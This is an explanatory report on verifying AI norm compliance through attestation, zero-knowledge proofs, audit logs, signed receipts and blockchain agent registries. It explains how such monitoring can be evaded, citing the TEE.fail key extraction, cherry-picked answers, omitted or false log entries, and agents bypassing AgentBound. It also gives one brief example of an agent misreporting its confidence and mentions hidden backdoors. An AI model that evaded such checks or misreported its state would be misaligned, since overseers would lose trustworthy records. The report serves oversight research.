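To connect the audited model to the customer's answer, the company could run its chatbot on hardware that reports what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. The check then has five steps:

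1. When the server starts, the chip isolates the protected software and hashes it.
2. That software loads the model and the prompt, hashes them too, and creates a new key for signing answers.
3. The customer's device sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the public half of the new key.
5. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It can then verify each answer with the new key.

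*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this kind of guarantee computational integrity, meaning that the machine ran the program its operator claims it ran. The program itself may still be badly designed. The software must also include the model and the prompt in its report, because a hash of the server software alone would let the company load any model.

The norm is one sentence in the chatbot's longer prompt, so the hash of the whole prompt won't match the hash the group anchored. The software could confirm that the prompt contains the exact sentence, but the next line might be an instruction to ignore it. An auditor would need to read the full prompt and publish its hash.

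Attestation adds little computing overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced the number of words a language model could produce per second by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. On ordinary processors, the loss was under 10%, although each answer could take up to 20% longer. This kind of trusted computing is already involved in constructing nearly half of all Ethereum blocks, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

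The security is weaker when the company owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack named TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their reports. They could then pass off unprotected machines as protected ones, including machines with Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against attackers who can physically open the server. That is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers. In the group's case, the company itself might cheat, and it can open its own servers. Renting the servers from an independent operator would help, but users would then have to trust the operator as well as the chip makers.

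### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which, much like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the company then computes a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the given input.

Such proofs are useful because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. For example, a language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 69 billion multiplications by the usual method, but checking the result takes only about 50 million. The checker multiplies a random column of numbers by the second table and then by the first, and compares the outcome with the same column multiplied by the claimed result. A wrong result would almost certainly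 fail this test. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, which also cover the model's other operations and keep the weights secret.

But the company has to do far more work than the checker. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving one calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu and colleagues reported a time of under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller. These methods are improving quickly, so newer systems may do better.

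At 15 minutes each, proving a million answers a day would take more than 10,000 machines running around the clock. Proving 100 disputed answers would take 25 hours of machine time, which two machines could complete in a day. The company would have to save the exact input and commit to the weights before any dispute arose, and the group could anchor that commitment.

Users don't need to trust a chip maker or an auditor under this arrangement, but they rely on the mathematics and the software that implements it. They also need some reason to care about the committed model, because the proof shows only that the model behind a particular commitment produced the answer, not how the company trained it.

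### Repeating the answer

An auditor with a copy of the model can run it again, which takes little computation, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. Rounding again caused the differences. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

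*TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tolerate the differences. The company saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The auditor repeats the calculations and checks that the results are close enough. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change made to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

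Some blockchain projects accept a result unless somebody challenges it within a set time, an approach called optimistic verification. If two parties disagree about a calculation with a billion steps, they compare their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. After about 30 rounds they have found the single disputed step, which a smart contract can recompute. This only works if somebody honest has access to the model and repeats the calculation to check the result.

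| Method | What it can establish | Whom or what people must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of training | The recorded data and code led to these weights | The auditor, who sees the data and weights | A share of the original training cost |
| Attestation | A machine was running this software, model and prompt | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | 4–8% less output on H100 chips |
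| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this answer to this input | The proof system and its software | Just under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Repeating an answer | The model could have produced this answer | The auditor, who has a copy of the model | At most about the cost of the original answer |

All the methods for checking an answer share a loophole. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the company could run the model 20 times and keep only the answer it liked best. That answer would still pass the check because it came from a genuine run. To prevent this, the company has to fix the random numbers before it sees the question, or attested software has to release the first answer automatically.

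### What the ledger adds to the proofs

A customer can verify an attestation using the manufacturer's certificate and can check a zero-knowledge proof on a laptop. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI tasks for iPhones and other devices, uses attestation with a transparency log. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in the log, and a device sends its data only to servers whose attested software appears there. *AIVS* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, goes further by requiring that people can verify evidence of an AI agent's actions "without contacting any server, blockchain, or authority". The evidence would fit in one file that someone could email.

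A ledger can still date the results, as it can date a company's private instructions, so the company couldn't commit to a more convenient model after a complaint. A blockchain can also act on a proof. As Fortune (2023) explains, when a program is too slow to run on Ethereum, developers run it elsewhere and put only a short proof on the blockchain. The blockchain's computers then check the proof instead of repeating the program. A smart contract could therefore pay the chatbot's operator only for answers with valid proofs. This would automate the payment without making the evidence any stronger.

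### Did the answer comply?

Suppose the customer asked, "Am I talking to a real person?" and the chatbot answered, "I'm Sam, your digital assistant." Even if the company proves that the agreed model wrote this with the norm in its prompt, the members could still disagree about whether the answer disclosed that Sam was an AI. Some customers would understand "digital assistant" to mean an AI, while others might picture an employee who answers messages online.

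A proof of the calculation can't resolve this, because the norm refers to what people understand. Xia and colleagues observe that, with current proof systems, people can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but not a language model with 13 billion parameters. Sun, Li and Zhang's proof for a model of that size is consistent with this, because it shows that the model did its arithmetic correctly, not that its behaviour met a specification. The chatbot rule also has no precise specification to verify against.

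Looking inside the model doesn't help much yet either. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that even developers find many properties of the most advanced models hard to verify directly. It also reports that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, can't yet reliably verify these properties for outsiders.

The company could ask a second AI model to judge each conversation and prove that this judge ran correctly. The proof would show that the judge had reached a particular verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong. Suppose the chatbot breaks the rule in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. It would flag 900 conversations correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. Cryptographic proofs for all 100,000 verdicts wouldn't change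 these figures. To measure the judge's accuracy, the group would have to have people read a sample of the conversations, and those people would sometimes disagree with one another.

Tests have the same limit. Secure hardware can attest that a certain model scored 98% on a certain test of honesty, which would stop a company from inventing the score, but it can't show whether the test measures what the members meant by their norm.

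### Losing a deposit for a missing proof

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* proposes that developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as voters decided. For example, the 100 members might vote for a set of training conversations in which an assistant says that it is an AI. A smart contract would hold the hash of this set, the company's deposit and a deadline. The contract would return the deposit if the company submitted a valid proof of training in time, and confiscate it otherwise.

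Under this plan, the company loses its deposit unless it produces evidence, so nobody has to catch it cheating. This removes one reason the deposits for punishing deception had to be large, which was that the company might escape detection. The group would still have to set the deposit higher than the company's gain from ignoring the vote.

It is hard to find a proof that the contract can check. The contract can't repeat a training run, and zero-knowledge proofs of training are impractical for large language models. It could instead accept a signed attestation from secure hardware, but the company might forge one if it controlled the machines. It could also accept a report from an auditor, who would then be an oracle. An honest company might also lose its deposit for accidentally deleting a checkpoint.

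The deposit would also not stop the company from training one model as the voters wished, recovering its money and then giving its customers a different model. To prevent this, the contract would have to keep part of the deposit and require regular evidence that the chatbot was running the approved weights.

### AgentBound's signed rules and receipts

A more modest approach is to leave the model alone and record each decision about whether it may act. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a system called AgentBound that does this for agents that spend money, publish content or use a company's software. It stands between the agent and the outside world, and compares every proposed action with three sets of rules:

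- The agent's permissions, such as a spending limit.
- A "behavioral constitution", in which the agent's owner sets out how it should use those permissions.
- A "site action contract", which describes what the action does to the website or service, including whether anyone can undo it.

Each comparison ends in "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest verdict applies. In Kaul and colleagues' example, an agent wants to launch an advertising campaign. The agent's permissions allow this, but version 3 of its constitution requires a review, so AgentBound holds the campaign until a human approves it. Human approval can satisfy the constitution, but it can't authorise anything outside the agent's permissions.

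AgentBound identifies each version of the signed constitution by its hash. Agents that run repeatedly without supervision receive, for every cycle, a new short-lived permission tied to the latest constitution. If the owner adds a rule on Monday evening, an agent that runs every morning will work under it on Tuesday.

After each decision, AgentBound produces a receipt containing the proposed action, the permission, the version and hash of the constitution, the verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, then AgentBound signs the whole document, including the agent's signature. An auditor can fetch the same versions of the rules, repeat the evaluation and confirm that it gives the same verdict, because the evaluation follows fixed logic and doesn't rerun the language model.

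Kaul and colleagues assume that AgentBound will store the receipts in an append-only, tamper-evident ledger. They don't call for a blockchain, and a transparency log would meet this requirement. They also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys or tampered with AgentBound, and that the agent can't bypass it. If an employee gives the agent a second password that works without AgentBound, anything the agent does with that password will leave no receipts.

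The receipts come closer than an anchored hash to showing which norms a system ran under, because each ties a specific version of the rules to a specific action. But they show which rules AgentBound applied, not which ones the model had read or learned. AgentBound would also be a poor fit for the chatbot rule. It could treat each message as an action, but it would have to use fixed logic to determine whether "digital assistant" was clear enough. The constitution also belongs to the agent's owner, here the company, and Kaul and colleagues leave rules shared by several parties for future work.

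AgentBound has no test results yet. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark and plan to publish results later. It would measure how often the system reaches the right verdict, how many forbidden actions get through, whether auditors can verify the receipts, and how much time the checks add. It would also compare the full system with versions that use only some of the rules, to test whether the constitution prevents violations that ordinary permissions miss. Kaul and colleagues specify the correct verdict for each scenario in advance, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well the system applies rules whose meaning people dispute.

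### The "proof of control" standard

The Advanced AI Society, an industry group, wants to make such evidence standard across the industry. It joined LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's branch for blockchain and related technology, as an associate member in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026). LF Decentralized Trust hosts the society's Proof-of-Control standard as a community lab and scheduled the introduction of version 0.1 for 23 September.

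According to LF Decentralized Trust's announcement, *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), the standard is meant to provide tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within the controls it was given. The evidence must be tied to a known operator and cover provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. Anyone should be able to check it without special access or having to trust the operator. The announcement doesn't explain what an agent would have to prove in each area, so developers can't use it to test whether an agent meets the standard.

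It also doesn't specify whether the evidence has to go on a ledger, and a transparency log would serve the stated purpose without a blockchain. Tricia Wang, who leads the society, sees a larger role for blockchain technology. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, reports her view that checks on trillions of transactions can rely "in part" on distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs. She argues that people can't supervise that many transactions themselves, and that the public shouldn't have to rely on AI companies, or on outside evaluators such as METR, to say what agents have done. The society's advisers include Bruce Schneier, despite his doubts about blockchains.

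Neither LF Decentralized Trust nor Roberts names an organisation that has adopted the standard. The nearest thing to a claim of adoption comes from a company that sells authorization checks based on cryptocurrency wallets. A post on its insumermodel blog, *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, describes Proof-of-Control as having three levels of evidence: self-verifiable, independently verifiable and cryptographically verifiable. The company rates its own product at the top level because it signs every answer and publishes the key for checking the signatures. A signed answer shows only that the wallet met some condition, such as holding a certain token, not that the agent then behaved well.

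The Linux Foundation hosts a second, more specific standard called TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. TRACE uses secure hardware to produce a signed record of the software an agent ran, the policies in force, the kinds of data involved and the tools it used. Such a record could show that the chatbot's company had loaded the agreed policy file. But the record depends on the hardware being secure, so a successful attack like TEE.fail could produce a convincing record of a policy the agent never ran under.

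### False and missing entries

The accuracy of all these records depends on whoever writes them. Suppose the company's software logs "Disclosed AI status: yes" at the start of every conversation, whatever the chatbot says. Anchoring the log each night would prove that nobody had altered the entries since, but thousands of them could still be false.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about oracles, which can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it was raining. AgentBound's receipts have the same weakness. Some rules depend on facts such as the agent's confidence. If the agent reports 95% when the true figure is 60%, the auditor will repeat the evaluation with the false number and get the same verdict.

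Missing entries are even harder to find. The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another working draft, warns that a malicious operator "can silently alter or omit log entries". Signing each entry exposes later changes, but the operator can still omit an entry by never creating it. Numbering the entries helps only if the operator doesn't control the numbering. The company could also run a second copy of the chatbot with no log.

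It is therefore safer for someone other than the company to write the entries or hold copies of them. The chatbot could give every customer a signed receipt with a hash of the conversation, and customers could check that the same hash appeared in the public log. Suppose 1% of customers did this. If the company left 200 embarrassing conversations out of the log, the chance that at least one customer would notice is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If it left out 20, the chance would be about 18%.

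## What do the literature reviews and working products show?

People can record a great deal about an AI system on a ledger, but the research and working products provide very little evidence that these records change how the system behaves. *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*, a 2025 systematic review, found few studies that proposed a way to measure this effect. The product with the best public data, a set of registries for AI agents, contains mostly placeholder entries and unreliable ratings.

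### From 7,110 search results to 46 studies

The review began on 28 May 2024 with a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The team looked for work that combined a term for blockchain, a term for AI and a term such as "ethics", "AI safety" or "human values". The search produced 7,110 results, which the team reduced in three steps:

1. They kept peer-reviewed work in English that contained a keyword from each of the three groups. This left 219 studies.
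2. Twenty-two students at Penn State checked the quality and relevance of these studies and rejected 155, which left 64.
3. The authors and a helper rejected another 18. Some were too short or said too little about how AI, blockchain and ethics are connected, and the team couldn't obtain the full text of others.

The review's conclusions come from a final sample of 46 studies. Dusan Ramljak told Penn State that the team had reviewed more than 7,000, but that was the number of search results.

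To pass the students' check, a study had to help answer at least one of seven questions. Four of these are about how blockchain can help with AI alignment or ethics, which favours papers by people who think it can. The other three leave more room for criticism, since they are about limitations, challenges or how useful blockchain is. The keywords also let in work with little connection to alignment, because "ethics" alone was enough to match the third group. The sample includes papers on fruit supply chains, accounting software and the registration of refugees.

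The review's quality scores are hard to interpret. It lists 31 papers from 2022 as communicating their findings clearly, but only eight of the 46 studies in its final sample date from that year. The scores must therefore cover a larger group, probably the 219, and they don't show how rigorous the final sample was. The search was also too early to include OpenMind's robot dog or the experiment with competing firms.

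### Positive wording is not evidence of effect

The team used software to analyse the language of the 46 papers. One method, topic modelling, finds words that tend to appear together. If "patient", "consent" and "hospital" often occur in the same papers, the software groups them, and a researcher names the group, for example "healthcare". The team divided the papers into five topics this way. More than 20 papers fall under "Blockchain and Social-Ethical Aspects", and far fewer fall under supply chains and humanitarian work. These counts show how much researchers write about each topic, but not what they found.

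The second method, sentiment analysis, measures how positive the language is. The team used TextBlob, a program that looks up words in a list of scores and averages them. Suppose "excellent" scores 1 and "safe" scores 0.5. The sentence "Blockchain is an excellent way to make AI safe" would then score 0.75, even if its author had never tested the idea. The sentence "The ledger halved the number of harmful answers" reports a success, but it might get a negative score because it contains "harmful".

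Most of the papers scored as mildly positive. Papers on AI ethics and data privacy averaged relatively high scores, while those on governance and supply chains were more cautious. The review interprets the positive scores as optimism, which is reasonable, but people who propose a system are usually optimistic about it. Papers about ethics may also score well because they use words like "fair" and "good" more often than papers about supply chains do.

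The review's framework sorts studies by whether they deal with technical details, particular industries or society as a whole. According to the abstract, this framework "demonstrates" the review's main claim, that combining blockchain with AI alignment "can substantially enhance robustness, promote public trust, and facilitate ethical compliance". But classifying studies can't demonstrate that anything became more robust, and "substantially" implies that somebody measured a difference.

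The discussion section is much more cautious, noting that "only a few studies propose criteria or metrics" for assessing blockchain-based alignment. The review recommends testing systems in pilot projects, using measures such as how often they detect bias. For the 100 members' chatbot, a suitable measure would be the share of conversations in which it told users that it was an AI, compared with and without a ledger.

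### What the 46 studies tested

The titles of the studies give a rough idea of their subjects:

| Subject | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 9 |
| Supply chains | 3 |
| False news and lies on social media | 3 |
| Everything else, including accounting, education, ethics and general AI policy | 31 |

The only title that contains the phrase "AI alignment" is that of Neulinger's own poster paper on proof of personhood. Many of the health studies are about securing medical records or patients' consent forms. This could help an AI system indirectly, by protecting its data from tampering.

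The review also describes each study in a sentence, and none of the 46 descriptions mentions a test of whether an AI system followed a norm. A short description could leave out such a test, though that would be an odd omission in a review of alignment. The study that came closest to investigating conduct, by Ballandies, examined how blockchain tokens affect human subjects' willingness to share information.

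Some of the researchers built working systems, such as Hawashin and colleagues' system for managing organ donation and transplants on a private Ethereum blockchain. According to the review, they assessed its privacy, security and confidentiality and compared it with existing systems. These are sensible tests for a medical database, but they don't measure whether a ledger would make an AI system allocate organs more fairly.

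Farooq and colleagues designed a system in which people vote on whether news stories are true. Each participant starts with a reputation of zero, gains reputation for correct decisions and loses it for incorrect ones. The blockchain prevents anyone from changing a vote later. The ledger records human judgements, and the incentives apply to the people making them.

The work of Calvaresi and colleagues is more relevant to AI norms. They connected a system of software agents to Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain. Smart contracts govern the agents' dealings and help settle their disputes, and the blockchain records each agent's behaviour so that others can decide whether to trust that agent. The review reports that this record can expose sensitive information and that complicated interactions between agents make faults in the contracts hard to find. It doesn't report that the agents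 behaved better than they would have with an ordinary database.

### A sceptical survey from blockchain researchers

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* covers more recent work and reaches a less enthusiastic conclusion. Most of its contributors belong to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic group with industry funding, and one of its two editors is also chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs. The contributors have more reason to overstate the usefulness of blockchains than to understate it, so their doubts are more persuasive.

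The survey reports that limited work has explored using DAOs to govern AI model development. Its main example is Inclusive.AI, which studied how token distribution and voting rules affected results and people's sense of fairness. The project didn't meaningfully test what a blockchain itself might add, such as a permanent record or automatic enforcement.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because a vote on a ledger can't retrain a model on a company's computers. For such off-chain models, the link between vote and action "is broken", according to the survey. Confiscating deposits as a penalty ("slashing") could partly repair it, but this requires proofs of training that are far from practical for the most advanced models. The survey calls blockchain-enforced governance of AI "a coherent long-run vision" that "remains technically premature".

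Even AI projects built around blockchains rarely let voters decide how a model should behave. Token holders in Bittensor, a network that pays people to train and run AI models, vote on how to manage its subnetworks and distribute rewards. Modulus Labs and Giza have explored DAOs for networks that verify AI calculations, but according to the survey, governance there covers only technical settings, not the models themselves.

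The survey cites one measured effect of public norms on a model. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which didn't use a blockchain, a model trained on principles from the public showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set. This is evidence that the content of norms can influence a model's behaviour through training, regardless of how the norms are recorded.

Neither that project nor similar ones have led AI companies to hand over meaningful control. The survey suggests that companies have little incentive to do so, and that unusual corporate structures meant to protect the public have given way to pressure from investors and suppliers of computing power. A ledger doesn't change those incentives. Even if companies were willing, some decisions would be unsuitable for a public vote. According to the survey, people could usefully help choose the data for the later stages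 of training or the safety standard a model must meet before release, but not the number of layers in a neural network.

### Prove AI and the history of training data

The survey lists "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among common misconceptions. It traces the idea partly to a widely cited IBM blog post, which argued that recording a model's data and answers on a blockchain would make the model trustworthy. One objection is that people can hide a backdoor in a model, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. There is no generally effective method for finding backdoors, even with access to the model's weights, so a record of where the data came from offers little reassurance. The survey describes publishing hashes of freely available models as useful, because users can then confirm that they have downloaded an unmodified copy.

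IBM also helped to develop a commercial product based on such records. In January, IBM (2024) announced that its consulting arm would work with Casper Labs, a blockchain software company, on a system to analyse AI training data and enforce policies on it across several organisations. In May, Casper Labs (2024) introduced the product as Prove AI. It would keep tamper-proof audit logs of training data on the Casper blockchain and connect to watsonx.governance, IBM's software for managing AI systems.

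Prove AI records where data came from and what happened to it. It was meant to enforce policies on how people handle that data, whereas the chatbot rule governs what a model says to a customer.

Suppose a logistics company trains a model to spot damaged parcels, and a contractor labels 500 damaged ones as sound. If the company keeps a log of who supplied each label and when, it can trace the wrong labels, remove them and retrain the model. This could save a lot of time after somebody notices the error. The log wouldn't reveal the error itself, because it doesn't show whether a label is correct.

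Casper Labs named one "design partner" at the launch, a logistics company called GreyscaleAI. Design partners help shape a product still in development, so this doesn't show that the product was widely used. Casper Labs built it partly for commercial reasons. Its chief executive, Mrinal Manohar, told SiliconANGLE (2024) that governments would make AI governance "a really big thing" and that the industry had not yet settled on its tools. Casper Network's *How to Govern AI?* says that stricter regulation was pushing businesses to manage their risks.

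A regulator might find an audit log useful even if it had no effect on the model. But to claim that the log changes how models behave, Casper Labs would have to compare the errors of models that companies developed with and without it. Counting the companies that use Prove AI, or the entries on its blockchain, wouldn't show whether the log had that effect.

### EQTY Lab's certificates

EQTY Lab sells tools that record parts of an AI system's history, and some of its projects use the distributed ledger Hedera. An early one was ClimateGPT, an AI model for questions about climate change. When Hedera announced the project, it said the tools would help people track where the model and its data came from.

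A later product, Verifiable Compute, adds evidence from secure hardware. EQTY Lab says that a "compliant" system can issue a certificate of its audit and lineage. Anyone can check the certificate in a web browser, immediately or years later. The certificate's value depends on how compliance is tested. A rule such as "use only approved data" is fairly easy to check if the approved files have known hashes, but compliance with the chatbot rule would be much harder to certify.

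Morrison (2025), in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, explained why such certificates appeal to regulators. Before joining EQTY Lab, she spent 17 years regulating healthcare for the US government, where companies still submit test reports as PDFs or even screenshots. Screenshots are easy to edit, so a signed record of which model took which test would be an improvement. In a demonstration with a medical imaging system, EQTY Lab's tool let people verify the process without seeing the details of the model. The company says producing this evidence added only 10% to the computing work. That figure doesn't indicate whether the imaging system made fewer mistakes.

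EQTY Lab launched a system on Hedera in October 2025 for observing AI agents and enforcing policies on them, with intended customers including governments and public safety agencies, according to crypto.news' *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera*. A Hedera case study of a related project with the consulting firm Accenture highlights a forecast that the AI market will be worth $4.8 trillion by 2033, a claim that 72% of medium and large businesses are deploying AI agents, and Hedera's capacity of more than 10,000 transactions a second. The first two figures describe demand for AI, and the third describes the ledger's speed. None of them measures how many governments use the product or how the agents behave.

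Policy enforcement could in principle affect what an agent does, for example if the software blocks the agent from opening a forbidden file. The block would work equally well without Hedera.

### An agent registry full of placeholders

The evidence on ERC-8004 is much better, because independent researchers have examined the whole record on three blockchains. ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard that is meant to help AI agents decide whether to deal with agents they don't know. Developers introduced it on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It has three parts:

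- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and the address of a file that describes it. The file can list the agent's services and say how to contact it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings, with labels for what they measure, such as "uptime" or "quality".
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all identity and reputation entries up to 13 May 2026. They explain that the description file covers an agent's identity and abilities. The file has no special field for the norms the agent should follow, although an owner could mention some in the description.

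| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no address for a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

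These figures suggest that only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file listing a service. Many of the others were placeholders created in bulk. A single transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents, and the top 1% of accounts there owned 58.5% of the total. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had valid files, but two templates accounted for 85.2% of the agents with a usable description. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of use.

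An identity on the registry also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays the same. Owners can sell the token that represents an agent and change the address of its description file. A buyer could therefore acquire an agent with good ratings and run a different model under the same identity.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent to fake

Ratings could help enforce norms if agents with bad records lost business. For example, customers of the company's chatbot could give it a 1 when it disclosed that it was an AI and a 0 when it didn't. Xiong and colleagues found that the Reputation Registry is not yet reliable enough for this.

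Reviewers don't use a common scale. Some rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. Still others use the rating field for an agent's revenue in dollars. All 2,946 ratings under the label "trade" on Base were 0, and all 957 under "miner-vouch" were 1, so the ratings under either label can't be used to tell agents apart.

The registry also accepts almost any number, which makes its averages very easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t with a single rating of

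(n + 1) × t − n × m.

If the chatbot had 20 ratings averaging 95, a competitor could reduce the average to 0 by submitting one rating of −1,900. Even the agent with the most ratings, 1,552 averaging 99.9, would have its average reduced to 0 by one rating of about −155,000.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but an owner could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect scores. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. The typical agent has so few ratings that one perfect score is enough to lift it to 90. Submitting a rating costs about 0.3 cents on Base, where the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times as much.

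The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first money came from and flagged those with a common source. This is only circumstantial evidence, because an exchange or an app might fund accounts for many unrelated people. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

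The blockchains correctly preserved the ratings from the flagged accounts, but those accounts may be fake. Without their ratings, 77.9% of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% of those on Base would have no ratings, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

The designers of ERC-8004 warn in the specification that false accounts can distort simple averages, and they leave users or specialised services to decide which reviewers to trust. The company Helixa already calculates its own scores for agents on Base. Xiong and colleagues argue that a wider system for assessing reviewers doesn't yet exist, and they recommend changing the standard itself. It could use the median instead of the average, so that an attacker would need about half of the ratings to control the result. It could also require proof of a payment or a completed task, and make reviewers pay a deposit that they would lose for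 a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether ratings change how agents behave, or whether manipulated ratings have caused anyone to lose money. A study of behavior would need to follow agents over time and check whether those with bad ratings lost customers and then improved. Researchers would currently have little data for such a study because there are so few genuine ratings.

The Validation Registry would be the most natural place to record whether an agent had obeyed a norm. An auditor could test the chatbot and enter a verdict with a link to the evidence. But Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main networks by 13 May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the registry because it didn't yet hold meaningful data. Xia and colleagues also count 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI or AI agents,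 only two of which are final, although they note that developers often use standards while they are still drafts.
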